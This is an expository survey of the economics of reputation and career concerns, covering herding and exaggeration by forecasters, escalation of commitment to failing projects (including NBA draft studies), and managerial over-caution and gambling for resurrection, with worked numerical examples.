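In a simple example, 20 forecasters all believe that growth will be normal with probability 0.5, high with probability 0.25 and low with probability 0.25. Those who are right share a prize of 120 equally. If all of them predicted normal growth, each would expect to win 3, and a single forecaster who switched to high growth would expect 30. In equilibrium, 10 predict normal growth, 5 high and 5 low, and each expects 6. The forecasts are split in proportion to the probabilities, even though all the forecasters agree that normal growth is most likely.

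If everyone who is right also receives a payment of 10, however many others are right, twelve forecasters predict normal growth and four predict each alternative. Paying for accuracy brings the forecasts closer together, so we expect more extreme forecasts from people whose employers care most about publicity.

Laster and colleagues found this pattern in the Blue Chip survey of American economic forecasters. Small independent forecasting firms, which can gain a lot from one famous success, published forecasts further from the consensus than banks and industrial companies did. This difference is better evidence of a motive than disagreement alone would be, though forecasters with unusual views may also be more likely to set up their own firms.

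Real forecasters may have all these motives at once, so Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, combine reputation, competition for accuracy and bias in a single model that researchers can estimate. A record of forecasts shows only the net effect of these motives. If some clients take forecasts at face value, the temptation to shade towards the consensus could cancel the temptation to exaggerate, and the forecasts would look honest.

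### Why a cluster proves little

Experts would say similar things even if they were all honest, though much popular writing about herds starts from that similarity. In the sales example, forecasters who report their best estimates produce forecasts half as spread out as their data, because each gives half the weight to an expectation they all share.

Forecasters also read the same statistics and often use similar models. Devenow and Welch (1996) noted that investors who buy the same fashionable shares may simply have received related information at the same time. Bikhchandani and Sharma call such behaviour "spurious herding". For example, if many investors sell shares when interest rates rise, they may all be responding to the rise. Even if trades still cluster after a researcher removes the effect of public news, Bikhchandani and Sharma doubt that data on trades alone can show whether the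 traders were learning from others, protecting their reputations or responding to how they are paid.

Estimize is a website where anyone can forecast company earnings. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Zhi Da and Xing Huang studied 1,773 of its users, a third of them financial analysts, and ran randomised trials that hid other people's forecasts from some of them. Users who could see the other forecasts gave weight to them, and their own forecasts became more accurate. The average forecast became less accurate, because users put less of their own information into it. People can therefore copy others simply to be right and still harm anyone who relies on the consensus. The trials don't measure how much reputation adds to this.

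### Which side of the forecast the outcome falls on

A better test compares forecasts with outcomes. If a forecaster reports the median of her beliefs, the outcome should be equally likely to fall on either side of her forecast. It will fall on the consensus side less than half the time if she has moved her forecast towards the consensus, and more than half the time if she has exaggerated how far she differs from it.

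Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, turned this into a statistic called S. It is the average of two shares:

S = ½ × (share of above-consensus forecasts that exceed the outcome + share of below-consensus forecasts that fall short of it)

The table gives the value of S that each motive would produce in the sales example, with the general expectation as the consensus.

| Forecaster's aim | Weight on own data | Forecast when data suggest 6% | S |
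|---|---|---|---|
| To report her best estimate | 0.50 | 4.0% | 0.50 |
| To seem able to clients who assume honesty | 0.25 | 3.0% | 0.35 |
| To win a contest | 0.62 | 4.5% | 0.57 |

Averaging the two shares protects the test against shocks that affect everyone. If an unexpected recession leaves 80 percent of all forecasts too high, 80 percent of those above the consensus exceed the outcome and only 20 percent of those below it fall short, so S is still 0.50. A researcher who looked only at the forecasts above the consensus would wrongly conclude that the forecasters were exaggerating.

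Bernhardt and colleagues applied the test to analysts' forecasts of company earnings. They found that analysts overshot the consensus in the direction of their private information, and they found no support for herding. The bias was large, but smaller when analysts had more information. The contest model also predicts this, since its forecasters exaggerate least when their data are good.

Eric Zitzewitz had reached a similar conclusion in *Measuring Herding and Exaggeration by Equity Analysts and Other Opinion Sellers* (2001), finding that analysts exaggerated their differences from the consensus. He measured the size of the bias by comparing how far the forecast and the outcome each lay from the consensus. In the contest example, each point of distance in the forecast corresponds to an average of only 0.81 points in the outcome, so the forecaster exaggerates her disagreement by a factor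 of 1.24. A forecaster who shaded towards the consensus, as in the second row, would have a factor of 0.5.

These results count against the simpler story in which forecasters persistently shade their forecasts toward the consensus and everyone believes them. They are more limited as evidence about reputation. An S of 0.50 can't prove that forecasters share everything they know, because S would also be 0.50 if clients expected the shading.

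### Forecasts over time and over a career

A forecaster who updates her predictions reveals something about her ability before the outcome is known. For instance, an able forecaster who knows a lot at the start may need to make only small revisions. A less able one could then look better by revising too little. Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996), in *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?*, built models of this kind, in which forecasters give up some accuracy to resemble able colleagues.

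Ehrbeck and Waldmann's models predict that forecasters will bias their forecasts towards the habits of able forecasters. In repeated forecasts of US Treasury bill rates, they found the opposite bias, towards habits typical of forecasters with large errors. They therefore rejected their models and thought that psychological explanations fitted better. Their result is evidence against the idea that forecasters imitate abler ones, but it doesn't rule out that forecasters are competing in a contest, where able forecasters too accept larger errors for a better chance of winning.

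In *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2002), Owen Lamont used *Business Week*'s annual survey of economists, which printed their names beside their predictions, to study whether forecasters' behaviour changed as they became established. Older and more established forecasters made more radical forecasts, and their accuracy fell as a result.

Experience would normally make forecasters more accurate, so Lamont attributed the pattern to reputation. The pattern fits Avery and Chevalier's account, in which people copy others while they are unsure of their own talent and stand apart later. An established forecaster may also have less to lose from a conspicuous mistake. However, forecasters who had stopped keeping up with new methods would also drift from the consensus and make larger errors. Evidence on who loses a job after a bold forecast, covered in a later section, would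 help to separate these explanations.

### Overconfidence and careless errors

Exaggeration need not be strategic. In the sales example, an honest forecaster would use the contest weight of 0.62 if she thought her data had an error variance of 0.62 when the true figure was 1. She would publish 4.5 percent and believe it. No test based on her forecasts and the outcomes could distinguish her from a contestant.

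Random mistakes have a similar effect. A forecast that is too high by accident is more likely to be above both the consensus and the outcome. If honest forecasters in the example added errors with a variance of 0.12 to their best estimates, then for each point between a forecast and the consensus, the outcome would again move only 0.81 points from the consensus in the same direction, on average. Zitzewitz's method would give the same factor of 1.24, even though no forecaster had tried to stand out or overrated her data.

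Forecasters' responses to public information can help separate the explanations. A contestant gives too little weight to public information because her rivals will use it too. In *Forecaster Misbehavior*, Broer and Kohlhas studied individual forecasts of US output and inflation in the Survey of Professional Forecasters and found that forecasters responded too strongly to both public and private information. A desire to differ from rivals does not easily explain the overreaction to public information, and overconfidence limited to private data would not explain it either. People who overrate their ability to interpret any news might respond this way.

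Lobo and a colleague found a related pattern in forecasts of the US purchasing managers' index, a monthly survey of manufacturers. The forecasts were too far from both the consensus and the index's recent values. The researchers linked the first tendency to a reward for having the single best forecast. Any habit of overreacting would produce the second, so the two results together do not show which cause is responsible.

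### Thirty years of currency forecasts

*Herding in the foreign exchange market* shows how much can depend on the choice of test. It uses survey forecasts of nine currencies against the US dollar, with the longest series starting in the mid-1990s and data up to December 2024. Most currencies had around 40 to 50 forecasters at a time, many of them at investment banks. For each currency and horizon, Allayioti and Garratt ran a separate test on every forecaster with at least 10 forecasts.

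Their first test related each forecaster's error to her earlier distance from the consensus. They found neither herding nor anti-herding in 51 percent of cases, anti-herding in 31 percent and herding in 18 percent. The share with neither was 63 percent for one-month forecasts and 42 percent for six-month forecasts, so biases were more common at the longer horizon. The S statistic also pointed to anti-herding.

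In a second test, Allayioti and Garratt checked whether a forecaster who had been above the consensus later revised her forecast downwards. By that measure, herding appeared in 86 percent of cases. The figure fell to 44 percent when they used an older consensus, which forecasters were more certain to have seen.

One problem is that this comparison uses the forecaster's old number twice. If her forecast was accidentally too high last month, the error also put it further above the consensus, and she will probably revise it down as she corrects the mistake. She then seems to be moving towards her colleagues even if she never looks at their forecasts. The same error biases the first test towards finding anti-herding, as the previous example showed. So neither percentage accurately measures how many people copied or exaggerated.

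Accidental errors are a serious possibility here because the forecasts were poor. At a horizon of one month, the average forecast's typical error was 30 to 53 percent larger than the error from assuming no change in the exchange rate. Allayioti and Garratt concluded that differences in opinion, noise and overreaction explained the results better than real herding did. They also tested the common idea that people look to others when the world is uncertain, but measures of market volatility, policy uncertainty and geopolitical risk made little difference.

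### Earnings forecasts and share recommendations

Some studies of financial analysts do find herding. In *Do Analysts Herd?*, Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Woojin Kim studied recommendations to buy or sell shares. Share prices reacted more strongly when an analyst moved away from the consensus than when she moved towards it, which suggests that investors expect analysts to follow each other and treat a departure as more informative. The weaker reaction to agreement might also mean that the price already reflected the majority's view. Analysts were more likely to herd if they worked at large brokerages or covered shares on which other analysts largely agreed.

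*Do Financial Analysts Herd?* uses mergers between brokerages to test for herding in earnings forecasts. A merger can reduce the number of analysts covering a company for reasons unrelated to its earnings. In the underlying model, having fewer analysts makes forecasts spread out if analysts herd, meaning they want to be close to each other, and draw together if they want to be different. The evidence supported herding. This test avoids some of the trouble with accidental errors, but it relies on the model being right about the effect of having fewer analysts and on mergers not changing analysts' work in other ways.

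Its result does not necessarily contradict the findings of Bernhardt and colleagues, because an analyst can give her own data too much weight and still move somewhat closer to her rivals when there are more of them. So evidence of exaggeration in earnings forecasts cannot rule out every strategic reason to conform.

The difference between recommendations and earnings forecasts fits the theory. A company publishes its earnings within months, and anyone can then rank the analysts by their errors, which makes a contest possible. A recommendation can't be checked against a single figure or on a fixed date, so evaluators have more reason to rely on what other analysts think, as the public did when judging advice on flood defences.

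Professional forecasts of earnings and the economy more often stray too far from the consensus than stay too close to it. Differences between employers and between career stages suggest that incentives are part of the reason, but overconfidence and noise can produce much of the same bias, and no test here measures how much each contributes. Ottaviani and Sørensen's correction does not depend on the answer. When the public belief is already strong, a manager who cares only about seeming able has a reason to copy, even if nobody shares his evidence.

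## Persisting with failing projects and refusing to admit error

The investors and forecasters in the previous section protect their reputations when they make a choice. A manager may have to protect hers again months later, when she finds out that she chose the wrong project. If she stops it, everyone learns that her first judgement was bad, but she can hide this for a time by continuing.

Suppose half of all managers are able. Able managers choose a good project 80 percent of the time and the others 50 percent of the time. Halfway through, each manager privately learns whether her project is good. Evaluators set her future pay before the final results arrive, so they see only whether the project is still running. Only bad projects get stopped, so

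reputation after stopping = (0.5 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.29

If evaluators expect managers to stop every bad project, a manager whose project is still running has a reputation of 0.62, and stopping would lower it by 0.33. Suppose her future pay would be $1 million higher if evaluators were certain she was able than if they were certain she was not. Stopping would then cost her $330,000. If she also owns 1 percent of the company, she bears 1 percent of any loss from continuing, so she will stop only if continuing would cost the company more than $33 million.

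When every manager with a bad project continues it, evaluators learn nothing from seeing a project continue, so the reputation of a manager who continues stays at 0.50. Stopping would still lower her reputation by 0.21, so she continues if the company's loss from continuing is below $21 million. If the loss is between $21 million and $33 million, some managers stop and others don't. At $26 million, about half stop.

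The risk of discovery reduces the temptation but doesn't reverse it. If the truth comes out half the time before evaluators set her pay, the two limits fall to about $11 million and $16 million. When it does come out, she is no worse off than if she had stopped, because either way evaluators learn only that she chose badly.

### What the manager knows and others don't

Researchers call this behaviour escalation of commitment. Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut (1989), in *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect*, gave an early explanation based on reputation. Their model has two equally likely states, each with a project that suits it. A talented manager is more likely to foresee the state before she chooses a project. A manager who doesn't foresee it picks a project at random and discovers the state partway through. If she picked the wrong project, she can still switch, and the gain from switching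 would exceed the cost. She doesn't know her own talent, but only she knows when she discovered the state.

A manager who foresaw the state never needs to switch projects, so switching proves that she learned it late. Suppose talented managers foresee the state 80 percent of the time and others 40 percent. The right project succeeds with probability 0.8 and the wrong one with probability 0.2. If half of managers are talented and evaluators expect nobody to switch, reputations are as follows.

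| What evaluators see | Reputation |
|---|---|
| She keeps her project and it succeeds | 0.54 |
| She keeps her project and it fails | 0.41 |
| She switches projects | 0.25 |

A manager who keeps the wrong project and fails looks better than one who corrects her mistake, because the failure might have been bad luck. Kanodia and colleagues prove that this holds generally in their model.

Their condition for escalation has the same structure as the limits of $21 million and $33 million. It compares the manager's immediate gain from switching with the future wages she would lose by switching. She always switches if the gain exceeds the wages she would lose when evaluators expect everyone to switch. She never switches if the gain is no larger than the wages she would lose when they expect nobody to switch. The manager in this model runs her own small firm before she looks for a job, so escalation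 can occur even when the only money at stake is her own.

An established reputation removes most of the problem. If evaluators are already 99 percent sure that she is talented, switching lowers their confidence only to 97 percent. Escalation also disappears if evaluators see what she sees, because they then learn nothing new from her decision. *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena* (Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia, 2009) reports experiments in which the difference between what decision-makers and evaluators knew played a key role in when people escalated.

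*Why Hang on to Losers?* (Boot, 1992) examines a manager's decision whether to sell a business. Everyone can see what she buys and sells, but only she receives signals about the future of the investments she started. Boot found that managers sell too few of these investments, which gives an outsider a reason to take over the company and sell them. The takeover threat is credible only for companies with moderately specialised assets. That makes sense if managers can hide little about very ordinary assets, because outsiders can judge those for themselves, and if outsiders can do little with very unusual ones.

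A manager may also learn about a project's quality gradually. Halac and Kremer (2020), in *Experimenting with Career Concerns*, study managers who delay quitting because recognising failure would hurt their reputations, such as a banker who rolls over a bad loan. Banks learn about loans mainly from bad news, namely defaults. In such settings, Halac and Kremer found that distortions tend to increase with the project's expected quality. The first example suggests one possible reason. If able managers chose well 95 percent of the time and the others 80 percent, stopping would cut a reputation from 0.50 to 0.20 instead of 0.29, because choosing a bad project would be a rarer mistake and stronger evidence of low ability. The results differ when managers learn from good news, such as a laboratory breakthrough.

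### Newcomers overreact and veterans underreact

A manager can often raise or cut a project's budget a little each year as she learns, rather than simply stopping or continuing it. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, found that a manager who wants to seem a fast learner will at first exaggerate what she has learned, but eventually become too reluctant to respond to new information.

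An example shows why the direction changes. Suppose the ideal budget differs from what everyone expects by an amount with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each year the manager privately observes that difference plus an independent error, which has a variance of 0.25 for a fast learner and 4 for a slow one. If both honestly set the budget at their best estimate, their changes to it have the following standard deviations.

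| Year | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.31 |

A fast learner adjusts a lot in the first year because her data are good, and then has little left to correct, while a slow learner barely adjusts at first and is still learning in year 3.

Evaluators who see the budgets but not the data will judge a manager by the size of her changes. Suppose they think she is equally likely to be a fast or a slow learner. A change of 0.8 in her first year raises their estimate of the probability that she is fast from 0.50 to 0.62. If their estimate is 0.50 at the start of her second year, the same change lowers it to 0.27. When a new manager's data justify a change of 0.5, making that change would lower the estimate to 0.44, so she has a reason to change the budget by more. In later years she has a reason to leave the budget alone, even when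 new data show that her first decision was wrong.

Prendergast and Stole's result comes entirely from evaluators learning about competence. It doesn't depend on whether the rewards for reputation rise faster or more slowly as reputation improves.

Lamont's finding that older economic forecasters made more radical forecasts does not necessarily contradict Prendergast and Stole. He measured how far forecasters were from other people, while their prediction concerns a person's distance from her own past decisions. An old forecaster who won't give up an unusual opinion would fit both. Ehrbeck and Waldmann's study of repeated Treasury bill forecasts is a more direct problem for the theory, because those forecasters did not imitate the revisions typical of their more accurate colleagues.

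### When changing one's mind looks good

In these examples, able people differ from others mainly in their first judgement. Wei Li showed in *Changing One's Mind When the Facts Change* (2007) that if they differ mainly in what they learn later, changing their minds can be a sign of ability.

Suppose every expert's first opinion on a yes-or-no question is right 60 percent of the time. Able experts, who are half the total, later discover the truth, and the others learn nothing. The client hears each expert's first and final opinions and then sees the answer. If everyone is honest, only able experts change their minds, so an expert who changes her mind and is right has a reputation of 1. An expert who keeps her opinion and is right has a reputation of 0.5, and anyone whose final opinion is wrong has a reputation of 0.

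An expert who has learned nothing can expect 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 if she keeps her opinion and 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 if she changes it for no reason. In equilibrium, a fifth of these experts pretend to have changed their minds. A client who praises people for changing their minds may therefore get some changes that no new fact supports.

Voters are often less forgiving of a reversal. In *Policy Gambles* (2004), Sumon Majumdar and Sharun Mukand studied governments that persist with failing policies because a reversal would damage their reputation for competence before an election. With the numbers from the first example, suppose a government with a reputation of 0.50 privately knows that its policy is failing. It beats a challenger at 0.40 if it keeps the policy, but loses if it reverses the policy, because its reputation falls to 0.29. If it cares only about winning, it will keep the policy however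 much harm it does. Against a challenger at 0.20, it could admit the mistake and still win.

### Other reasons to continue

People also persist when nobody is judging their ability. A sunk cost is money or effort that nobody can recover, so it should not affect later decisions. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, found that theatre customers who had paid more for a season subscription attended more plays over the next six months. They attributed such behaviour to a wish not to appear wasteful, which is a concern about thrift rather than ability. Wang, in *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects*, combined 20 experiments and found that sunk costs had a large effect.

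A manager who cares about her reputation can appear to be influenced by sunk costs even when she isn't. Kanodia and colleagues suggest extending their model to projects with more stages, where discovering later that a project is failing is a stronger sign of poor foresight. A manager would then abandon a project early, when she has spent little, but refuse to abandon it later, when she has spent a lot.

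Some apparent escalation is sensible. In *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, Camerer and Weber (1998) describe a film with a budget of $150 million and expected revenue of $200 million. If the studio has already spent $200 million and needs another $85 million to finish, it should finish, although it will lose $85 million overall. Delaying the decision to quit can also be valuable. A restaurant chain might complete an overpriced renovation at one branch to find out whether to renovate the rest.

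Finally, the person who chose a project may simply be too optimistic about it. Two questions help to separate these explanations.

| Reason for continuing | Would she continue if evaluators saw all her information? | Would a successor continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation for ability | No | No |
| Sunk-cost thinking | Yes | Perhaps, if the spending still feels like the successor's own loss |
| Optimism about her own choice | Yes | Probably not |
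| Real value of waiting | Yes | Yes |

Researchers can't tell from a successor's decision whether the previous manager continued a failing project to protect their reputation or because they were optimistic about it. Changing what evaluators know would be a better test, though few employers would agree to do this for a study.

### Highly drafted basketball players

Professional basketball has unusually detailed records of how employers treat their earlier choices. In the National Basketball Association (NBA) draft each year, teams take turns choosing new players, and the weaker teams generally choose first. An early choice is a large commitment, but after a season or two the team has plenty of evidence about how good the player is.

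Barry Staw and Ha Hoang (1995) studied players chosen in the first two rounds of the NBA draft from 1980 to 1986 and found that those chosen earlier got more playing time than their performance justified. According to *Are Sunk Costs Irrelevant?* (Leeds, Leeds and Motomura, 2013), being chosen one place earlier added 22.8 minutes of playing time in a player's second season and 13.8 in his fifth. The first choice would therefore play about 638 more minutes in his second season than the twenty-ninth, and few players exceed 3,000 minutes in a season.

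Camerer and Weber expected this effect to disappear once they allowed for rational explanations. For example, a weak team that chooses early may have nobody better to play, and an early choice may have qualities that last year's statistics miss. They collected data on 229 players drafted from 1986 to 1991 and first reproduced the original result, with an effect of 22 minutes of playing time per draft place in year 2 and 11 minutes in year 5.

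Camerer and Weber then predicted each player's performance from past performance and draft order. After they controlled for that prediction, draft order still affected playing time, but by about half as much. The effect fell from 14 minutes per place in year 2 to 2 minutes in year 5, and was statistically significant only in years 2 and 3. Leeds and colleagues cite almost 30 minutes for year 3 from the version published in 1999, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. Camerer and Weber also acknowledged that teams might have started with optimistic beliefs and revised them too slowly.

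Leeds and colleagues took a different approach with 409 players drafted from 1995 to 2005. First-round players in those years received guaranteed three-year contracts, while second-round players often had no guarantee. If teams play someone more because they have already committed money to him, playing time should drop between the last first-round choice and the first second-round choice. They also looked for a drop at the end of the lottery choices, which go to teams that missed the playoffs and attract more publicity. They found no drop at either point, and the few significant estimates had the opposite sign.

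This is good evidence against a special commitment to players with guaranteed money. It is weaker evidence against the earlier studies, because an effect that declines by the same number of minutes with each place would produce no sudden drop. Also, the second-round players who play enough to enter the data are unusually good ones.

A later study by Alexander Hinton and Yiguo Sun compared salaries instead. The University of Guelph's *Highly Paid NBA Players Often Get More Court Time Than Deserved* (2019) reports that when two players performed equally well, the better-paid one played slightly more. Hinton had wondered whether teams feared seeming wasteful if they benched expensive players. A salary may also reflect skills that the statistics don't capture.

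Even if the effect is real, reputation is not an obvious explanation for it. Anyone can look up a player's statistics, so keeping him on the court hides little. Camerer and Weber add that owners often take part in draft decisions. Leeds and colleagues point out that the general manager usually leads in choosing players, while the coach, whose job depends on winning, decides who plays. One person held both positions in only about 6 percent of their observations.

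### When someone else inherits the project

Basketball trades also provide a test of inheritance, because a player's new team didn't make the original draft choice and has no reason to defend it. If teams were defending their choices, the effect of draft order should weaken after a trade. Camerer and Weber included trades in their analysis and found that they did not help explain the apparent escalation. This is some evidence against both the reputation and self-justification explanations, although small samples could have missed an effect.

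Camerer and Weber describe three studies outside sport that point the other way:

- Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput (1997) found that banks' tendency to write off bad loans was correlated with turnover among their managers.
- David Schoorman (1988) found that supervisors' ratings of employees depended on whether they had hired those employees themselves.
- Anne McCarthy, Schoorman and Arnold Cooper (1993) found that entrepreneurs who had founded their businesses invested more in them than those who had bought theirs.

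All three are consistent with people escalating to protect their reputations, but Camerer and Weber note that honest differences of opinion could also explain them. A supervisor who hired someone probably thought well of him then and may still. The founders' behaviour is the hardest to attribute to reputation, because an owner has no employer to impress.

In the bank study, more write-offs after a change of manager don't prove that the old manager wrote off too little, for two further reasons. A bank with many bad loans may dismiss its managers because of them, in which case the loans cause the turnover. A new manager may also write off too much, since people will blame her predecessor for the losses and her own later results will look better.

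### Replacing the manager or rewarding her for stopping

In the first example, a successor who learned that the project was bad would stop it at once, because the mistake wasn't hers. But a company that replaces its manager may lose what the old manager privately knew about the project. By Prendergast and Stole's reasoning, the newcomer may also cancel or expand too much to seem a fast learner.

A company can instead keep the manager and let someone else decide whether to continue the project. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (1989) examined this advice in a working organisation and found conditional support for it, but no support for another common suggestion, reducing the risks of failure.

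Paying managers to stop can also work in the model. Suppose continuing a bad project would cost the company $5 million. Stopping saves the manager $50,000 on her shares but costs her $330,000 in future pay, so a payment of just over $280,000 would persuade her. A manager with a good project would refuse the payment, because stopping would cost her the same $330,000 and her share of the profits. But the payment cuts the career value of choosing well from $330,000 to $50,000, so managers may take less care over their first decision.

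*A Theory of Takeovers and Disinvestment* (Lambrecht and Myers, 2007) reaches a similar conclusion about managers who delay closing a declining company for reasons other than reputation. Golden parachutes (large payments to departing executives) may lead them to close it sooner. The basketball and inheritance studies don't test such payments.

Employers could also promise to ignore a manager's decision to stop a project when they judge her ability. Kanodia and colleagues considered this unrealistic over a whole career, and knew of no company with binding contracts that tied promotion to long histories of decisions and results. Employers would not need to make this promise if a review showed evaluators the same evidence the manager has, because she would then have nothing to hide.

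The problem is also smaller where failure is normal. Camerer and Weber suggest that biotechnology companies avoid escalation because their managers judge many small projects together. Another possible explanation is that stopping a project barely harms a manager's reputation. If able managers picked a successful drug 10 percent of the time and other managers 5 percent, stopping a project would lower the probability that a manager is able only from 0.50 to 0.49.

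## Excessive caution and desperate gambles

Concern for reputation can also stop a manager from starting a project. In the second half of his paper on career concerns, Holmstrom argued that economists had not explained why managers and companies disagree about risk. A large company loses almost nothing by paying its manager a constant salary, and she would then have no reason to refuse a good risk. He argued that they disagree because competition for managers rules out a constant salary, as an earlier section described.

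In the first of his two examples, a manager searches for investments that only she can see and proposes at most one. Suppose that half of all managers are able, and that able managers succeed with probability 0.8 and others with probability 0.4. As in the first section, success raises her reputation to 0.67 and failure lowers it to 0.25. Her expected reputation if she proposes an investment is 0.50, the same as if she proposes nothing. A risk-neutral manager is therefore willing to propose whatever the company would like best. A risk-averse manager says that she found nothing worth doing, which nobody can disprove.

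Suppose her future pay is $1 million times her reputation, and her utility is the square root of that pay. Making the investment is then as bad for her as losing $24,000 of certain pay. Another project might succeed 62 percent of the time under able managers and 58 percent under others. It has the same overall chance of success, 0.6, but its result reveals so little about her ability that the equivalent loss is only about $200. She prefers this project even if the first would earn the company much more.

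Giving the manager a stake in the profits would bring her preferences closer to the owners'. Holmstrom thought stock options might work better than shares, because options let her gain from success without losing from failure, but he left the question for later research.

### When nobody can check the manager's information

In Holmstrom's second example, the manager can no longer prove the facts about the project she proposes, as she could in the first, and this makes even a risk-neutral manager too cautious.

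A manager decides whether to invest in a single project, which gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. The project succeeds with probability s if she is able and half the time if she is not. Only she observes s, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, but she doesn't know whether she is able. The company wants her to invest whenever s is above 0.5.

Suppose evaluators expect her to do that. Since they cannot see s, they judge every investment as if its s were 0.75, the average among the projects that managers accept. Half of all managers are able, so her reputation starts at 0.50. A success raises it to 0.60 and a failure lowers it to 0.33. If her s is 0.75, investing leaves her reputation at 0.50 on average. With a lower s, she is more likely to fail than evaluators suppose, so investing would lower her reputation on average. She therefore declines, and her reputation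 stays at 0.50.

Evaluators who understand this will expect her to invest only when s is above 0.75, but that raises the average again.

| s above which evaluators expect investment | Reputation after success | Reputation after failure | s above which she actually invests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.94 |

The process stops only when nobody invests. Holmstrom compared it to George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which buyers pay for average quality, so owners of better cars withdraw until the market collapses. Here, managers with weaker projects withdraw because evaluators hold them to the same standard as managers with stronger projects.

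The total collapse depends on the manager caring about the project only for its effect on her reputation. If each unit of profit were worth as much to her as 0.11 of reputation, there would be an equilibrium in which she invests when s is above 0.75. The company would then get three quarters of the profit that ideal decisions would bring. Holmstrom also suggested that companies may have detailed, centralised investment procedures both to control which projects go ahead and to judge their managers properly.

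### When caution turns into gambling

So far, equal gains in reputation have been worth the same to the manager. Often, though, she keeps her post if her reputation is above some level and loses it otherwise. Suppose she cares only about keeping her post and is considering the earlier project, which moves her reputation from 0.50 to either 0.67 or 0.25.

| Reputation she needs | Chance of keeping the post if she declines | Chance if she invests | Her choice |
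|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% | Whatever suits the company |
| 0.4 | 100% | 60% | Declines |
| 0.6 | 0% | 60% | Invests |
| 0.7 | 0% | 0% | Whatever suits the company |

If she needs 0.4, she refuses the project when a success earns 1 and a failure loses 1, although the company would gain 0.2 on average. If she needs 0.6, she accepts it even when a failure loses 3, and the company loses 0.6 on average. Her taste for risk and her information are the same in both cases, so the same person can seem timid in one job and reckless in another.

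Protection against failure can have a similar effect. In *Managerial Incentives and Capital Management* (1986), Holmstrom and Joan Ricart i Costa allowed companies to guarantee that a manager's pay would not fall after a failure. The company still has to raise her pay after a success, or rivals will hire her. If her pay can't fall below what a reputation of 0.50 would earn, the project is worth 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.50, or 0.60, to her. She wants to invest in almost anything that might make her look good, so the company has to ration her capital.

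### Safe projects and usual methods

David Hirshleifer and Anjan Thakor, in *Managerial Conservatism, Project Choice, and Debt* (1992), studied managers judged by people who can see whether a project succeeded but not how ambitious it was. Suppose one project earns 10 with probability 0.9, another earns 20 with probability 0.7, and both earn nothing if they fail. The second is worth 14 on average and the first 9, but a manager who wants to avoid a visible failure picks the first. Lenders also prefer the first project, because they want to be repaid and don't share in the larger profit. A manager's caution can therefore make it easier for a company to borrow.

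Jeffrey Zwiebel's *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation* (1995) explains why managers may avoid a method that is better than their industry's usual one. Evaluators can compare a manager with rivals who use the same method and remove the luck they share, but they can't do this for a manager who uses an unusual method.

Suppose a manager knows that she is one standard deviation better than average, and she loses her post if evaluators think she is below average. With the usual method, comparison reduces the variance of the noise in her results to 0.5, and her risk of dismissal is 8 percent. With the unusual method, the variance is 1.5 and her risk is 21 percent. Better average results from the unusual method don't help her, because evaluators expect the improvement and subtract it. The example ignores what her choice of method might reveal. It also depends on her knowing that she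 is good, since a manager with no idea of her own ability would face a 50 percent risk with either method.

Managers who know their own ability may also take too much risk by overinvesting, a result that *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2026) attributes to Ying Chen (2015). Suppose that, in the first example, managers know whether they are able, and evaluators think that anyone who declines the project is not. A less able manager then expects a reputation of 0.42 if he invests and zero if he declines, so he invests even though his project has only a 0.4 chance of success.

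Caruana and Celentani (2002), in *Career Concerns and Contingent Compensation*, found that whether a manager invests too much or too little depends on her reputation. In their model, good managers can foresee whether a project will succeed and bad ones learn nothing, so each manager discovers which kind she is. A manager with a poor reputation invests too much, one with a middling reputation too little, and one with a high reputation efficiently. The first three rows of the table above, read from bottom to top, show the same order, although Caruana and Celentani did not assume a fixed threshold for keeping the post.

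To see why managers underinvest, suppose a project costs 1 and returns 2 with probability 0.6, and half of all managers are good. If every manager acted in the company's interest, only a good manager who foresaw a failure would decline, so declining would prove that she was good. A bad manager would then expect a reputation of 0.30 if she invested and 1 if she declined. She therefore turns down a profitable project to look as if she had foreseen a failure.

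### Gambling for resurrection

Political scientists apply the same reasoning to war. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke 1994) studies heads of state who know more than voters about a foreign conflict. Voters who cannot judge the decision to fight may remove leaders whose wars go badly. This deters reckless leaders. However, a leader who expects to be removed if he ends the war now has a reason to keep fighting, because defeat would leave him no worse off than a poor settlement. He is then gambling for resurrection, which means taking a risk with poor expected value because only a lucky success can save his position.

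A leader can have reason to gamble even when voters are not judging his ability. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey 2008) assumes that everyone has the same information and that supporters become more loyal when the outcome is better. Suppose a leader needs a majority of 51 people, each of whom supports him with a probability equal to his country's share of the disputed prize. A settlement that gives his country 40 percent leaves him about a 7 percent chance of staying in office. A gamble that is equally likely to bring 20 or 60 percent has the same average but raises his chance to 46 percent. A leader who can settle for 60 percent already has a 93 percent chance of staying in office, so he has little reason to gamble.

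Goemans and Fey's main case is Germany's decision in January 1917 to launch unrestricted submarine warfare. By their account, German leaders knew this would probably bring the United States into the war, but they were desperate for a peace good enough to keep them in power. The case shows that leaders knowingly took a terrible risk, but it is weaker evidence of their motive. Leaders who believed defeat would ruin the country might have gambled even if their own positions were safe.

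Chiozza and Goemans, in *Peace through Insecurity*, tested the theory on a much larger scale, using yearly data on 1,505 leaders of 162 countries from 1919 to 1992. If leaders gamble to stay in office, those at greater risk of losing it should start more international crises, and victory should make them safer. Since a crisis can also endanger a leader, Chiozza and Goemans estimated the two effects together.

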